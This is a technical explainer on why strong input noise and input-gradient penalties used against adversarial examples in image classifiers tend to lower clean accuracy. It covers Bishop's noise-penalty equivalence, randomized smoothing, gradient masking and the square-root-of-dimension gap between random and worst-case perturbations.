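# Why strong input noise and gradient penalties lower test accuracy when used against adversarial examples

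## Adversarial examples and the two simplest defences against them

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels them. To a person, an altered photograph looks the same as the original. The classifier makes the mistake because its output changes sharply when its input changes slightly, so an obvious remedy is to make the classifier smoother. Two simple ways to do this are to add random noise to the training inputs and to penalise the classifier during training for being sensitive to its input. Both methods predate the discovery of adversarial examples. Weak noise or a weak penalty often raises accuracy on ordinary test data, but when either is strong enough to stop adversarial examples, it usually lowers that accuracy.

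### What an attacker may change

A classifier takes an input $x$, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on numbers called weights, written $\theta$. Training adjusts the weights to make a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small on average over many examples, where $y$ is the correct label for $x$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the trained classifier labels correctly.

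An attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, and its size is measured by a norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, while the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may use under a given norm. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 lets an attacker move one pixel across its whole range or a thousand pixels by 8 of their 255 steps. An $\ell_\infty$ budget below 1 rules out the one-pixel change but allows a small change to every pixel.

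Common $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 0.3 on MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses these budgets too. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so changing each one by 8/255 gives a total change with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74.

If the classifier labels $x$ correctly, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example when $\delta$ is within the budget and the classifier gives $x+\delta$ a different label. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest known attack within the budget. It can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. It is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, because someone may find a better one.

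In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that small deliberate changes to images can cause far more errors than larger random ones. They searched for the smallest change to each image that would alter its label, and found changes that were hard to see in every network they studied. One of their MNIST networks made no errors on its training images under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, but mislabelled all of them under deliberate changes averaging 0.058 per pixel. Even under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, 51% of images were still labelled correctly.

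Szegedy and colleagues concluded that deep networks can mislabel inputs very near an input $x$ that they label correctly, which breaks a smoothness assumption that was natural before this result. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely hits.

### Two ways to flatten a classifier

If the output jumps about near the training points, training ought to flatten it there. Noise training does so by giving the network a freshly disturbed copy of each input every time it comes round:

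$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(\theta,\, x+\xi,\, y)\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average and $\xi$ is a random vector whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. The label stays the same when the noise changes the input, so the network has to learn one answer for a cloud of points around $x$. The cloud is isotropic, meaning that it spreads equally in every direction in input space.

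A gradient penalty works on the slope itself. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ records how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. (Ordinary training uses a different gradient, the one with respect to the weights.) The penalty adds the squared length of the input gradient to the loss, with a strength $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2\big].$$

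The argument for a gradient penalty as a defence is that a smaller gradient limits the harm any sufficiently small change to the input can do, whatever its direction. A small change $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$, which is at most $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_2$ when $\delta$ has $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon$. This approximation holds close to $x$, but an attacker's budget may allow much larger changes. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) discusses an early objection of this kind, that such a penalty constrains the network only very near its training examples.

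### From better generalisation to defence

Neither method was originally a defence against adversarial examples. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), Drucker and Le Cun penalised the input gradient to make networks perform better on unseen data, reasoning that small changes in an input should not change the output. The method is called double backpropagation because it uses backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives layer by layer, twice. The first pass computes the input gradient, and the second computes how the penalty on that gradient depends on the weights (*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, 2019).

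Input noise was also already in use to improve generalisation. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, called it a commonly used heuristic for this purpose and noted that a network trained with it in effect learns a blurred version of its target. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, credited Sietsma and Dow (1991) with demonstrating the improvement in experiments. He attributed this to noise smearing out each data point, which makes it harder for the network to fit the peculiarities of individual examples. He also proved that, for small noise, training with noise is equivalent to penalising input derivatives.

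Bishop treated the strength of such a penalty as a compromise between a model too flexible to generalise and one too rigid to capture the structure in the data. When generalisation was the goal, researchers had no reason to increase the strength past the point where test accuracy peaked, but defending against adversarial examples gave them one.

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried cleaning the inputs before they turned to the gradient penalty. They trained an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, to turn adversarial images back into the originals, and this removed most of the errors. But the autoencoder and the classifier together form one larger network, and when they attacked that network, it was fooled by even smaller changes than the classifier alone. They concluded that the classifier itself had to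 learn flat regions around its training data.

Their "deep contractive network" was meant to penalise the derivatives of the final output with respect to the input. Because this was expensive to compute, they penalised the derivatives of each layer with respect to the layer before it:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_j \lambda_j \left\| \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}} \right\|,$$

where $h_j$ is the output of layer $j$ and $h_0$ is the input. The shortcut is stricter than the original aim. A network can have a steep layer followed by one that cancels it, and the layer-by-layer penalty punishes the steep layer anyway.

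Gu and Rigazio tested this penalty alongside noise training on MNIST. In one network, the penalty raised the average distortion that an attack needed from 0.087 to 0.102, and noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ raised it to 0.095. Clean error rose by a fraction of a percentage point in both cases. The gains were modest, and attacks on the penalised networks still succeeded on every image. Average distortion also does not measure how many images would withstand attacks limited to a fixed distortion. According to *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), several later authors claimed that the layer-wise version hurt clean accuracy and added only marginal robustness.

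Penalising the full input gradient soon became practical. In *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016) approximated the penalty by comparing ordinary training gradients at an input and at a slightly shifted copy of it. They reported better results than with standard weight penalties on both clean and adversarial digits.

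Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revisited double backpropagation and tried a range of penalty strengths $\lambda$. Among the values that preserved at least 97% of the original accuracy on normal validation images, they chose the one that worked best against attacks built on other networks. Classifiers trained with this mild penalty resisted those attacks well but still appeared vulnerable to white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's own weights and gradients.

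### The standard comparison, and a vote over noisy copies

Adversarial training replaces the random disturbance with the most damaging one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the weights solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

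At each training step, an attack searches for a $\delta$ that raises the loss, and the network then learns from the altered input. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), needs the least computation because it takes only one step, to $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and moves back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the permitted region.

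Noise training minimises the average loss over a neighbourhood of each input, while adversarial training minimises the maximum loss there. In an early MNIST experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained control networks with random per-pixel noise. These networks still mislabelled 86% to 90% of fast-gradient-sign images, compared with about 18% for a network trained on the attack itself.

Randomized smoothing also uses noise, but at prediction time. It starts from any classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, by majority vote:

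$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\xi) = c\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

In practice one draws many noisy copies of the input, runs $f$ on each and counts the labels. The vote is only as good as $f$ is on noisy images, which is why noise training is the natural way to prepare $f$. In return the vote comes with a proof. If the winning label has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, Cohen and colleagues showed that no change shorter in $\ell_2$ norm than

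$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This $R$ is the certified radius. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$ it is about $1.28\,\sigma$, so a larger noise level buys a larger radius as long as $f$ can still read the images. Noise training alone carries no such guarantee, and its robustness has to be measured by attack.

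### Why a weak attack proves little

Measuring a model's robustness by attacking it is unreliable, because an attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. The usual cause is gradient masking, where the gradient no longer points usefully towards the nearest adversarial example, so an attack that follows the gradient doesn't find one.

The gradient penalty invites this problem in a way that the formula makes plain. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the input gradient equals

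$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x (z_y - z_{\text{other}}),$$

where $z$ denotes the scores and $p_y$ the probability given to the correct label. Training can shrink this by making the score gap change slowly with the input, which is what a defender wants. It can also shrink it by making the network extremely confident, so that $1-p_y$ is nearly zero. Suppose the score gap is 12. The wrong label then has a probability of about six in a million. Multiply all the scores by ten and that probability falls below $10^{-52}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Every decision is the same as before, and so is every adversarial example, but the attack receives a gradient of zero and stays where it is.

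In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. PGD failed against it until they divided the classifier's scores by a constant. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers and, for all but one, obtained lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

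Randomness can also hide adversarial examples, because the gradient from a single noisy draw is a poor estimate of the average gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) averaged the gradient over many draws to get around this. They found that seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on masked gradients, and their attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues withstood their attacks.

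They also listed warning signs: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size fails to bring accuracy to zero. People still miss such signs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) showed with a simple plot that one recent defence's loss surface was so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed on it. High robust accuracy for a noise-trained or gradient-penalised network is therefore credible only if it has been measured with these stronger attacks.

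### The claim

As $\sigma$ or $\lambda$ increases from zero, with the network and dataset fixed, clean accuracy often rises at first and then falls. Robust accuracy at the usual budgets usually becomes substantial only after clean accuracy has dropped below its starting point. The result depends on the data, the network and the budget.

A drop in clean accuracy does not by itself count against the method, because robustness may have a price that everyone pays. Let $A_0$ be the best clean accuracy with no demand for robustness, $A^*$ the best that any classifier can reach at a given level of robustness, and $A_m$ what a particular method reaches at that same level. Then

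$$A_0 - A_m = (A_0 - A^*) + (A^* - A_m).$$

The first bracket is the unavoidable loss of accuracy and the second is the extra loss caused by the method. No experiment measures $A^*$ directly, but adversarial training gives a lower bound. If an adversarially trained network is equally robust and has clean accuracy $A_{\text{adv}}$, then $A^*$ is at least $A_{\text{adv}}$, and the extra loss from noise or the penalty is at least $A_{\text{adv}} - A_m$. It is less clear how much of the remaining gap, $A_0 - A_{\text{adv}}$, is unavoidable. Robey found on CIFAR-10 that pushing training further towards robustness raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, but a trade-off within one family of methods may be due to those methods as much as to the problem itself.

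## How input noise penalises sensitivity, and why it must be large

Bishop showed that weak noise acts like a gradient penalty, which follows from a short expansion of the loss. Defending against an attacker requires much stronger noise, because a random step hardly ever points in the direction an attacker would choose.

### From averaged loss to a penalty

Take an input $x$ and add a small noise vector $\xi$. To second order, the loss becomes

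$$L(x+\xi) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L \cdot \xi + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^\top H \xi .$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. It describes how the input gradient changes as the input changes.

Now average over the noise. The middle term disappears because each coordinate of $\xi$ is as often positive as negative. The last term is a sum of products $H_{ij}\,\xi_i\xi_j$. When $i$ and $j$ differ, the two coordinates are independent and their product averages to zero. When $i = j$, the product averages to $\sigma^2$. Only the diagonal entries of $H$ survive, and their sum is the trace:

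$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\, L(x+\xi) \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H .$$

So noise raises the expected loss wherever the loss surface curves upwards around $x$, and curvature in every direction counts equally. The cubic terms also average to zero, which leaves an error of order $\sigma^4$.

With squared loss, $L = (f(x)-y)^2$ for a network with a single output $f$, the chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts: $2\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ and $2(f-y)\nabla^2 f$. Taking the trace gives

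$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\,(f(x+\xi)-y)^2 \approx (f-y)^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2 + \sigma^2 (f-y)\,\Delta f ,$$

where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ along each coordinate. Without the last term, this is Bishop's equivalence: training with noise amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty of $\sigma^2$ times the squared gradient of the output. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, state it with the qualification "up to higher order terms".

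The last term is also of order $\sigma^2$, so small noise alone does not justify dropping it. It vanishes if the network is linear near $x$, since then $\Delta f = 0$, or if the network fits its target exactly, since then $f - y = 0$. It also nearly vanishes when the same input can have different targets, if the network is well trained. The best fit under squared loss is the average target, so positive and negative residuals cancel. Noise shifts this best fit by order $\sigma^2$, which leaves a term of order $\sigma^4$. Early in training, the residuals are large and these conditions may not hold. The term can then be positive or negative, so the noise does not act purely as a penalty.

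For a linear model with squared loss, the formula is exact at every noise level because the higher derivatives are zero. For a nonlinear network, it can fail when the noise is large. Suppose the network's output varies along one direction like the wave $\cos(kx)$. Averaging over noise multiplies the wave by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, while the expansion multiplies it by $1 - k^2\sigma^2/2$. With $k\sigma = 0.5$, the two factors are 0.882 and 0.875. With $k\sigma = 2$, the true factor is 0.135, but the expansion gives $-1$, which would invert the wave. If the output varies this way along many directions at once, the exponents add, so a noise level that seems small for each pixel may already be far too large for the expansion.

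Many modern networks also violate the smoothness assumption. They use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is piecewise linear. Inside each piece, $\Delta f$ is exactly zero. Strong noise, however, moves the input into other pieces, whose slopes cannot be determined from the derivatives at $x$.

Campbell and colleagues describe the exact effect with the heat equation. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise blurs it just as heat spreads through a solid, and a larger $\sigma^2$ corresponds to more time for the heat to spread. They used a penalty on the output's gradient to imitate this averaging, so that one run of the network would approximate an average over many noisy copies of the input. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they retrained an ordinary network for one pass through the data with the penalty set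 for $\sigma = 0.25$. Its certified accuracy (the share of test images that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size) was comparable to that of a network trained on noise from the start. This suggests that the equivalence is useful at noise levels well beyond the infinitesimal, but the result was not due to the penalty alone, because they also added noise to half of the training images.

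### Why the penalty fades as confidence grows

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, and there the penalty behaves differently. Take two classes, and let $z$ be the score of the correct class measured relative to the other. The network gives the correct class the probability $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the loss is $L = -\log s$. Differentiating with respect to $z$ gives

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = -(1-s), \qquad \frac{d^2L}{dz^2} = s(1-s).$$

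By the chain rule, the Hessian in the input is

$$H = s(1-s)\,\nabla z\,\nabla z^\top - (1-s)\,\nabla^2 z .$$

If the network is locally linear, $\nabla^2 z$ is zero. The trace of $\nabla z\,\nabla z^\top$ is $\|\nabla z\|_2^2$, so the noise adds

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\; s(1-s)\,\|\nabla z\|_2^2 .$$

The factor $s(1-s)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the predicted probability $s$ is 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as $s$ approaches 0 or 1. A penalty on the loss gradient fades even faster, because $\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 = (1-s)^2\|\nabla z\|_2^2$.

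| Probability of the correct class, $s$ | Weight on $\|\nabla z\|_2^2$ from noise, $s(1-s)$ | Weight from a loss-gradient penalty, $(1-s)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 |

Under squared loss, Bishop's equivalence is therefore between input noise and a penalty on the slope of the network's output. With cross-entropy, neither noise nor a loss-gradient penalty constrains that slope with constant strength.

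A network can shrink a loss-gradient penalty without becoming more robust by scaling up its scores, and this shrinks the noise term too. If $z = 2$ and $\|\nabla z\|_2 = 1$, the product $s(1-s)\|\nabla z\|_2^2$ is 0.105. Multiplying all the scores by five increases the squared gradient 25-fold, but $s(1-s)$ falls to about 0.000045, so the product drops to 0.0011.

This second-order formula underestimates the penalty from noise when a network has very steep scores, because the expansion at $x$ misses the large loss on noisy copies that land on the wrong side of the boundary. For a linear score, the share of copies that cross can be calculated exactly. Let $m = z/\|\nabla z\|_2$ be the distance from $x$ to the boundary. Noise moves the input towards or away from the boundary by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the share that crosses is $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, with $\Phi$ as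 in the formula for the certified radius. Raising the confidence alone increases the loss on these copies, so training has to move the boundary to avoid the crossings.

This pressure nearly disappears once the boundary is a few $\sigma$ away. If the boundary is at a distance of 0.5, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves 16% of the copies across it, and noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ moves 2.3%. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about three copies in ten million cross, so training will practically never include one. An attacker with a budget just above 0.5 crosses every time. Noise can thus push a boundary out to perhaps two or three times $\sigma$, but it creates almost no pressure to move it further.

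A theorem by Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, points the same way for networks with many classes. They consider the features that a network computes just before its final linear layer. Suppose that Gaussian noise on the input moves those features by at most $r$ with probability $\eta$. Under the same second-order approximation, and with all scores bounded by $K$, the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the input Hessian satisfy

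$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{8}{\sigma^4}\Big(\eta\, w^2 r^2 + 4(1-\eta)K^2\Big),$$

where $w$ is the length of the longest weight vector in the final layer. Features that stay put under noise therefore imply a loss surface with little curvature. Because of the factor $\sigma^4$, equal stability under noise twice as strong gives a bound sixteen times tighter. But the theorem limits curvature and leaves the gradient itself free, so it does not rule out adversarial examples. It also relies on an approximation that gets worse as $\sigma$ grows.

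### The average step and the worst step

An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$ by moving the input straight along the gradient. A noise vector $\xi$, whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, changes the loss by about $\nabla_x L\cdot\xi$. This weighted sum of the entries is also Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\|\nabla_x L\|_2$. A typical random step therefore moves the input by about $\sigma$ along the gradient direction, and half of the time it lowers the loss.

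The noise level $\sigma$ must be close to $\varepsilon$ for a typical random step to go as far in the harmful direction as the attacker does. Even when $\sigma$ equals $\varepsilon$, only 16% of noise vectors go at least that far. This estimate gives only the order of magnitude of $\sigma$, because a network that labels almost every noisy copy correctly has boundaries several $\sigma$ away. But if $\sigma$ is a tenth of $\varepsilon$, the noise will hardly ever go as far in that direction as the attacker does.

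The noise moves the input by about $\sigma$ in each of the $d$ directions of input space, not just along the gradient, so by Pythagoras its total length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. To match an attack of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient, $\sigma$ must be about $\varepsilon$, which makes the noise about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ long. Only a fraction $1/d$ of its squared length lies along the gradient.

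For $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise has a length of $0.5\sqrt{d}$, which is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image ($d = 3{,}072$) and about 194 for an ImageNet image at the common resolution of 224 by 224 pixels ($d = 150{,}528$). The attack it is meant to match has a length of 0.5 in both cases. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no image is further than $0.5\sqrt{d}$ from a uniform mid-grey, so the noise is at least as large as the difference between the image and a blank grey square.

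Bishop's equivalence offers little guidance at this noise strength. It relies on a second-order expansion around each training point, and noise this large moves the input far outside any region where such an expansion of a deep network is likely to hold. The training procedure is the same as with the weak noise that improves generalisation, but the strong noise needed for a defence puts the network in a different regime.

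Another difficulty is that training uses a limited number of noisy copies to estimate the average loss over noise. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem, 2019) argues that high-dimensional inputs need many more samples. Even in the locally linear case above, a single draw gives a poor estimate of the penalty. The draw's first-order effect on the loss has a standard deviation of $\sigma(1-s)\|\nabla z\|_2$, whereas the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 s(1-s)\|\nabla z\|_2^2$. If $\sigma\|\nabla z\|_2 = 0.1$ and $s = 0.9$, the penalty is 4.5% of that standard deviation, and it would take roughly 500 draws at one image to reduce the sampling error to the size of the penalty. The problem is less severe in training because all images share the same weights, so errors at different images partly cancel.

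Alfadly and colleagues avoided sampling by directly computing an approximation to the network's average output under Gaussian noise. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this gave as much robustness to noise as enlarging the training set 3 to 21 times with noisy copies. However, even an exact average removes only the sampling error, not the gap between the network's sensitivity in a typical direction and in the worst one.

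The MNIST control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues isolates that gap. Their attack moved every pixel up or down by 0.25, and they trained one control network on images in which each pixel moved up or down by 0.25 at random. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so both changes have a length of $0.25\sqrt{784} = 7$ and differ only in their pattern of signs. The control network still erred on 86.2% of the adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network with no defence. A second control, trained with noise drawn uniformly between $-0.25$ and 0.25, erred on 90.4%. The noise-trained networks had an average confidence of over 97% on the images they misclassified.

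Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector. The noise often has almost no effect on the loss, and often makes the example easier. They describe adversarial training as a search for the hard examples among the noisy ones. Random sampling is a poor way to find them, because the attack's perturbation has one of $2^{784}$ possible sign patterns.

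The experiment used one small dataset and a one-step attack. A stronger attack could only have made the control networks do worse, so the weak attack does not explain the noise's poor result. But the noise was moderate, so the experiment did not test noise large enough to satisfy the $\sqrt{d}$ rule. For an attack of length 7, the rule requires a standard deviation of up to 7 per pixel, on pixels that range from 0 to 1.

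### Classifiers that withstand noise and fail to attacks

The same factor of $\sqrt{d}$ explains why ordinary classifiers already tolerate a lot of noise. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) showed that a linear classifier's robustness to random noise exceeds its robustness to attacks by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. If the boundary is a flat surface at distance $r$ from the input, a step in a random direction must be about $r\sqrt{d}$ long to reach it. Only the step's component perpendicular to the boundary moves the input closer, and for a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions that component is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

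Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries and to attackers who have only partial freedom. They let the attacker choose the best direction within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. With high probability, the shortest successful change then has a length of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r .$$

Setting $m = d$ gives the ordinary attack, and $m = 1$ gives purely random noise. Even a little choice of direction helps an attacker far more than a large random change does. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the best one, and a change of that size may still be hard to see in a large photograph.

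For a nonlinear classifier, the theorem requires the boundary to be nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues define the boundary's curvature $\kappa$ as one over the radius of the largest ball that fits against it on either side, and they require $\kappa r$ to be at most a small constant times $m/d$. Roughly, this is because a random step travels about $r\sqrt{d}$ before it meets the boundary, and over that distance the boundary bends by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa r^2 d$. The bend must be small compared with $r$, so $\kappa r d$ must be small.

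They tested the prediction on four networks, two small ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. For subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, the measured lengths were on average within 10% of the formula, which strongly supports it over that range. The comparison left out the purely random case, $m = 1$, where the flatness condition is hardest to meet. They illustrated that case with a single ImageNet picture, for which $\sqrt{d}$ is close to 400 and the noise that fooled the network was plainly visible.

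Fawzi and colleagues call this factor a "blessing of dimensionality", since a classifier can tolerate random noise even when its boundary lies very close to the data. The same fact weakens noise training as a defence, because a network can correctly classify nearly every noisy training example while its boundary is only a small fraction of the noise's length away from the data.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, put a probability on this. Suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance $\varepsilon$ and that random changes are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\rho$ around the input. The probability that such a change crosses the boundary is at most

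$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\rho^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

On a CIFAR-10 image, a random change up to five times as long as the attack crosses the decision boundary with probability below $10^{-27}$. At ten times the attack's length, the bound is about one in ten million. It rises to 30% only when $\rho$ approaches $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, about 55 times the attack's length. The $\sqrt{d}$ rule therefore also gives the length at which random noise begins to reach the boundary.

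Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, then applied 2,000 random changes to each test image that an attack could flip. For pairs of neighbouring classes, an attack could flip a median of 90% of the images that the network had labelled correctly. Random changes five times as long as the attack's flipped only 2.6% of those images, even with 2,000 tries per image. At ten times the length, the figure was 41%. For a standard ImageNet network, it was 2.5% at ten times the length, as one would expect from the higher dimension of its inputs.

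The 41% is far more than the bound allows for a flat boundary at the measured distance, since 2,000 draws, each with a one-in-ten-million chance, would almost never succeed. The most likely explanation is that the networks fail at even smaller distances than the attack found. The attack searched along a single gradient direction, so it gave only an upper limit on the true distance. If the boundary were half as far away, 2,000 draws would nearly always include one that crossed it.

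Sutton and colleagues also trained networks with noise. In the strongest setting with independent noise for each pixel, they moved each pixel by a uniform random amount between $-1$ and 1, which gives the noise a length of about 32. Averaged over nine pairs of classes, test accuracy fell from 93.3% to 84.1%. The share of correctly labelled test images that an attack could flip stayed at 90%, and the average length of the shortest attack found rose only from 0.91 to 1.01. Weak noise, which moved each pixel by at most 0.1, cut the average attack length to 0.51.

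The unchanged 90% is weaker evidence against noise training than it seems, because the attack could use a length of up to 5, ten times the budget of 0.5 used above. A defence could protect against attacks at small budgets and still fail this test. The average length is a better guide, but it covers only images that the network labels correctly and the attack can flip, and noise training changed which images those were. Sutton and colleagues note that the less accurate networks probably lost the images nearest the boundary, which would raise the average without making the networks more robust. Even so, the average rose by only about a tenth, while accuracy fell by nine percentage points.

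In their theory, when the data come right up to the boundary, with no gap between the classes, random noise causes errors at a steady rate however high the dimension. With a fixed gap, errors under noise of a given total length become exponentially rare as the dimension grows. An accurate classifier usually has such a gap, so a random search rarely finds its adversarial examples.

Sutton and colleagues overstate the difficulty for randomized smoothing when they conclude that defences based on random sampling may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. Their exponential bound applies to noise of a fixed total length $\rho$, but smoothing fixes the noise level per pixel $\sigma$, so the length grows with $\sqrt{d}$. With $\rho = \sigma\sqrt{d}$, the bound tends to $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\varepsilon^2/2\sigma^2}$, which does not depend on $d$. Smoothing does not have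 to search for rare failures because its noise is long enough to make them common, but noise this long also heavily disturbs the images.

### Small changes to every pixel

Matching an $\ell_\infty$ attacker requires even stronger noise. This attacker can move every pixel by $\varepsilon$, which raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. If the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels, this equals $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2$, so the noise level needed to match it is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ for each pixel. At the usual budget of 8/255, this is 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 12 on ImageNet, although a pixel's whole range is 1.

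Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that no choice of noise avoids this growth with the number of dimensions $d$. They require randomized smoothing to give the same guarantee for every base classifier. If the winning label leads the runner-up by more than a share $\gamma$ of the votes, no change within the budget $\varepsilon$ may alter the result. Against $\ell_2$ changes, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 2\varepsilon/\gamma$ is enough for any $d$. Against $\ell_\infty$ changes, the variance of any noise distribution must grow in proportion to $d$ for at least 99% of the pixels.

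The proof begins with a single attack $v$. If the noise and the noise shifted by $v$ were easy to tell apart, a base classifier could detect the shift and change its vote. A guarantee for all classifiers therefore requires the two distributions to overlap almost completely, with a total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) of at most $\gamma$. In one dimension, a distribution that changes this little under a shift of length $\ell$ can put a probability of at most $\gamma$ on any interval of length $\ell$, so it must be spread over a range of at least about $\ell/\gamma$.

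In $d$ dimensions the attacker can use the corners of the permitted cube, where every pixel changes by $\varepsilon$ and the total length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. Blum and colleagues constructed at least $d/2$ such changes at right angles to one another, if need be leaving some pixels alone. The noise has to be wide along all of them at once. Adding the widths by Pythagoras gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\xi\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon^2 d^2}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2}.$$

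Repeatedly removing the pixel with the greatest variance and applying the argument to the remaining pixels shows that the noise can't be concentrated in a few pixels.

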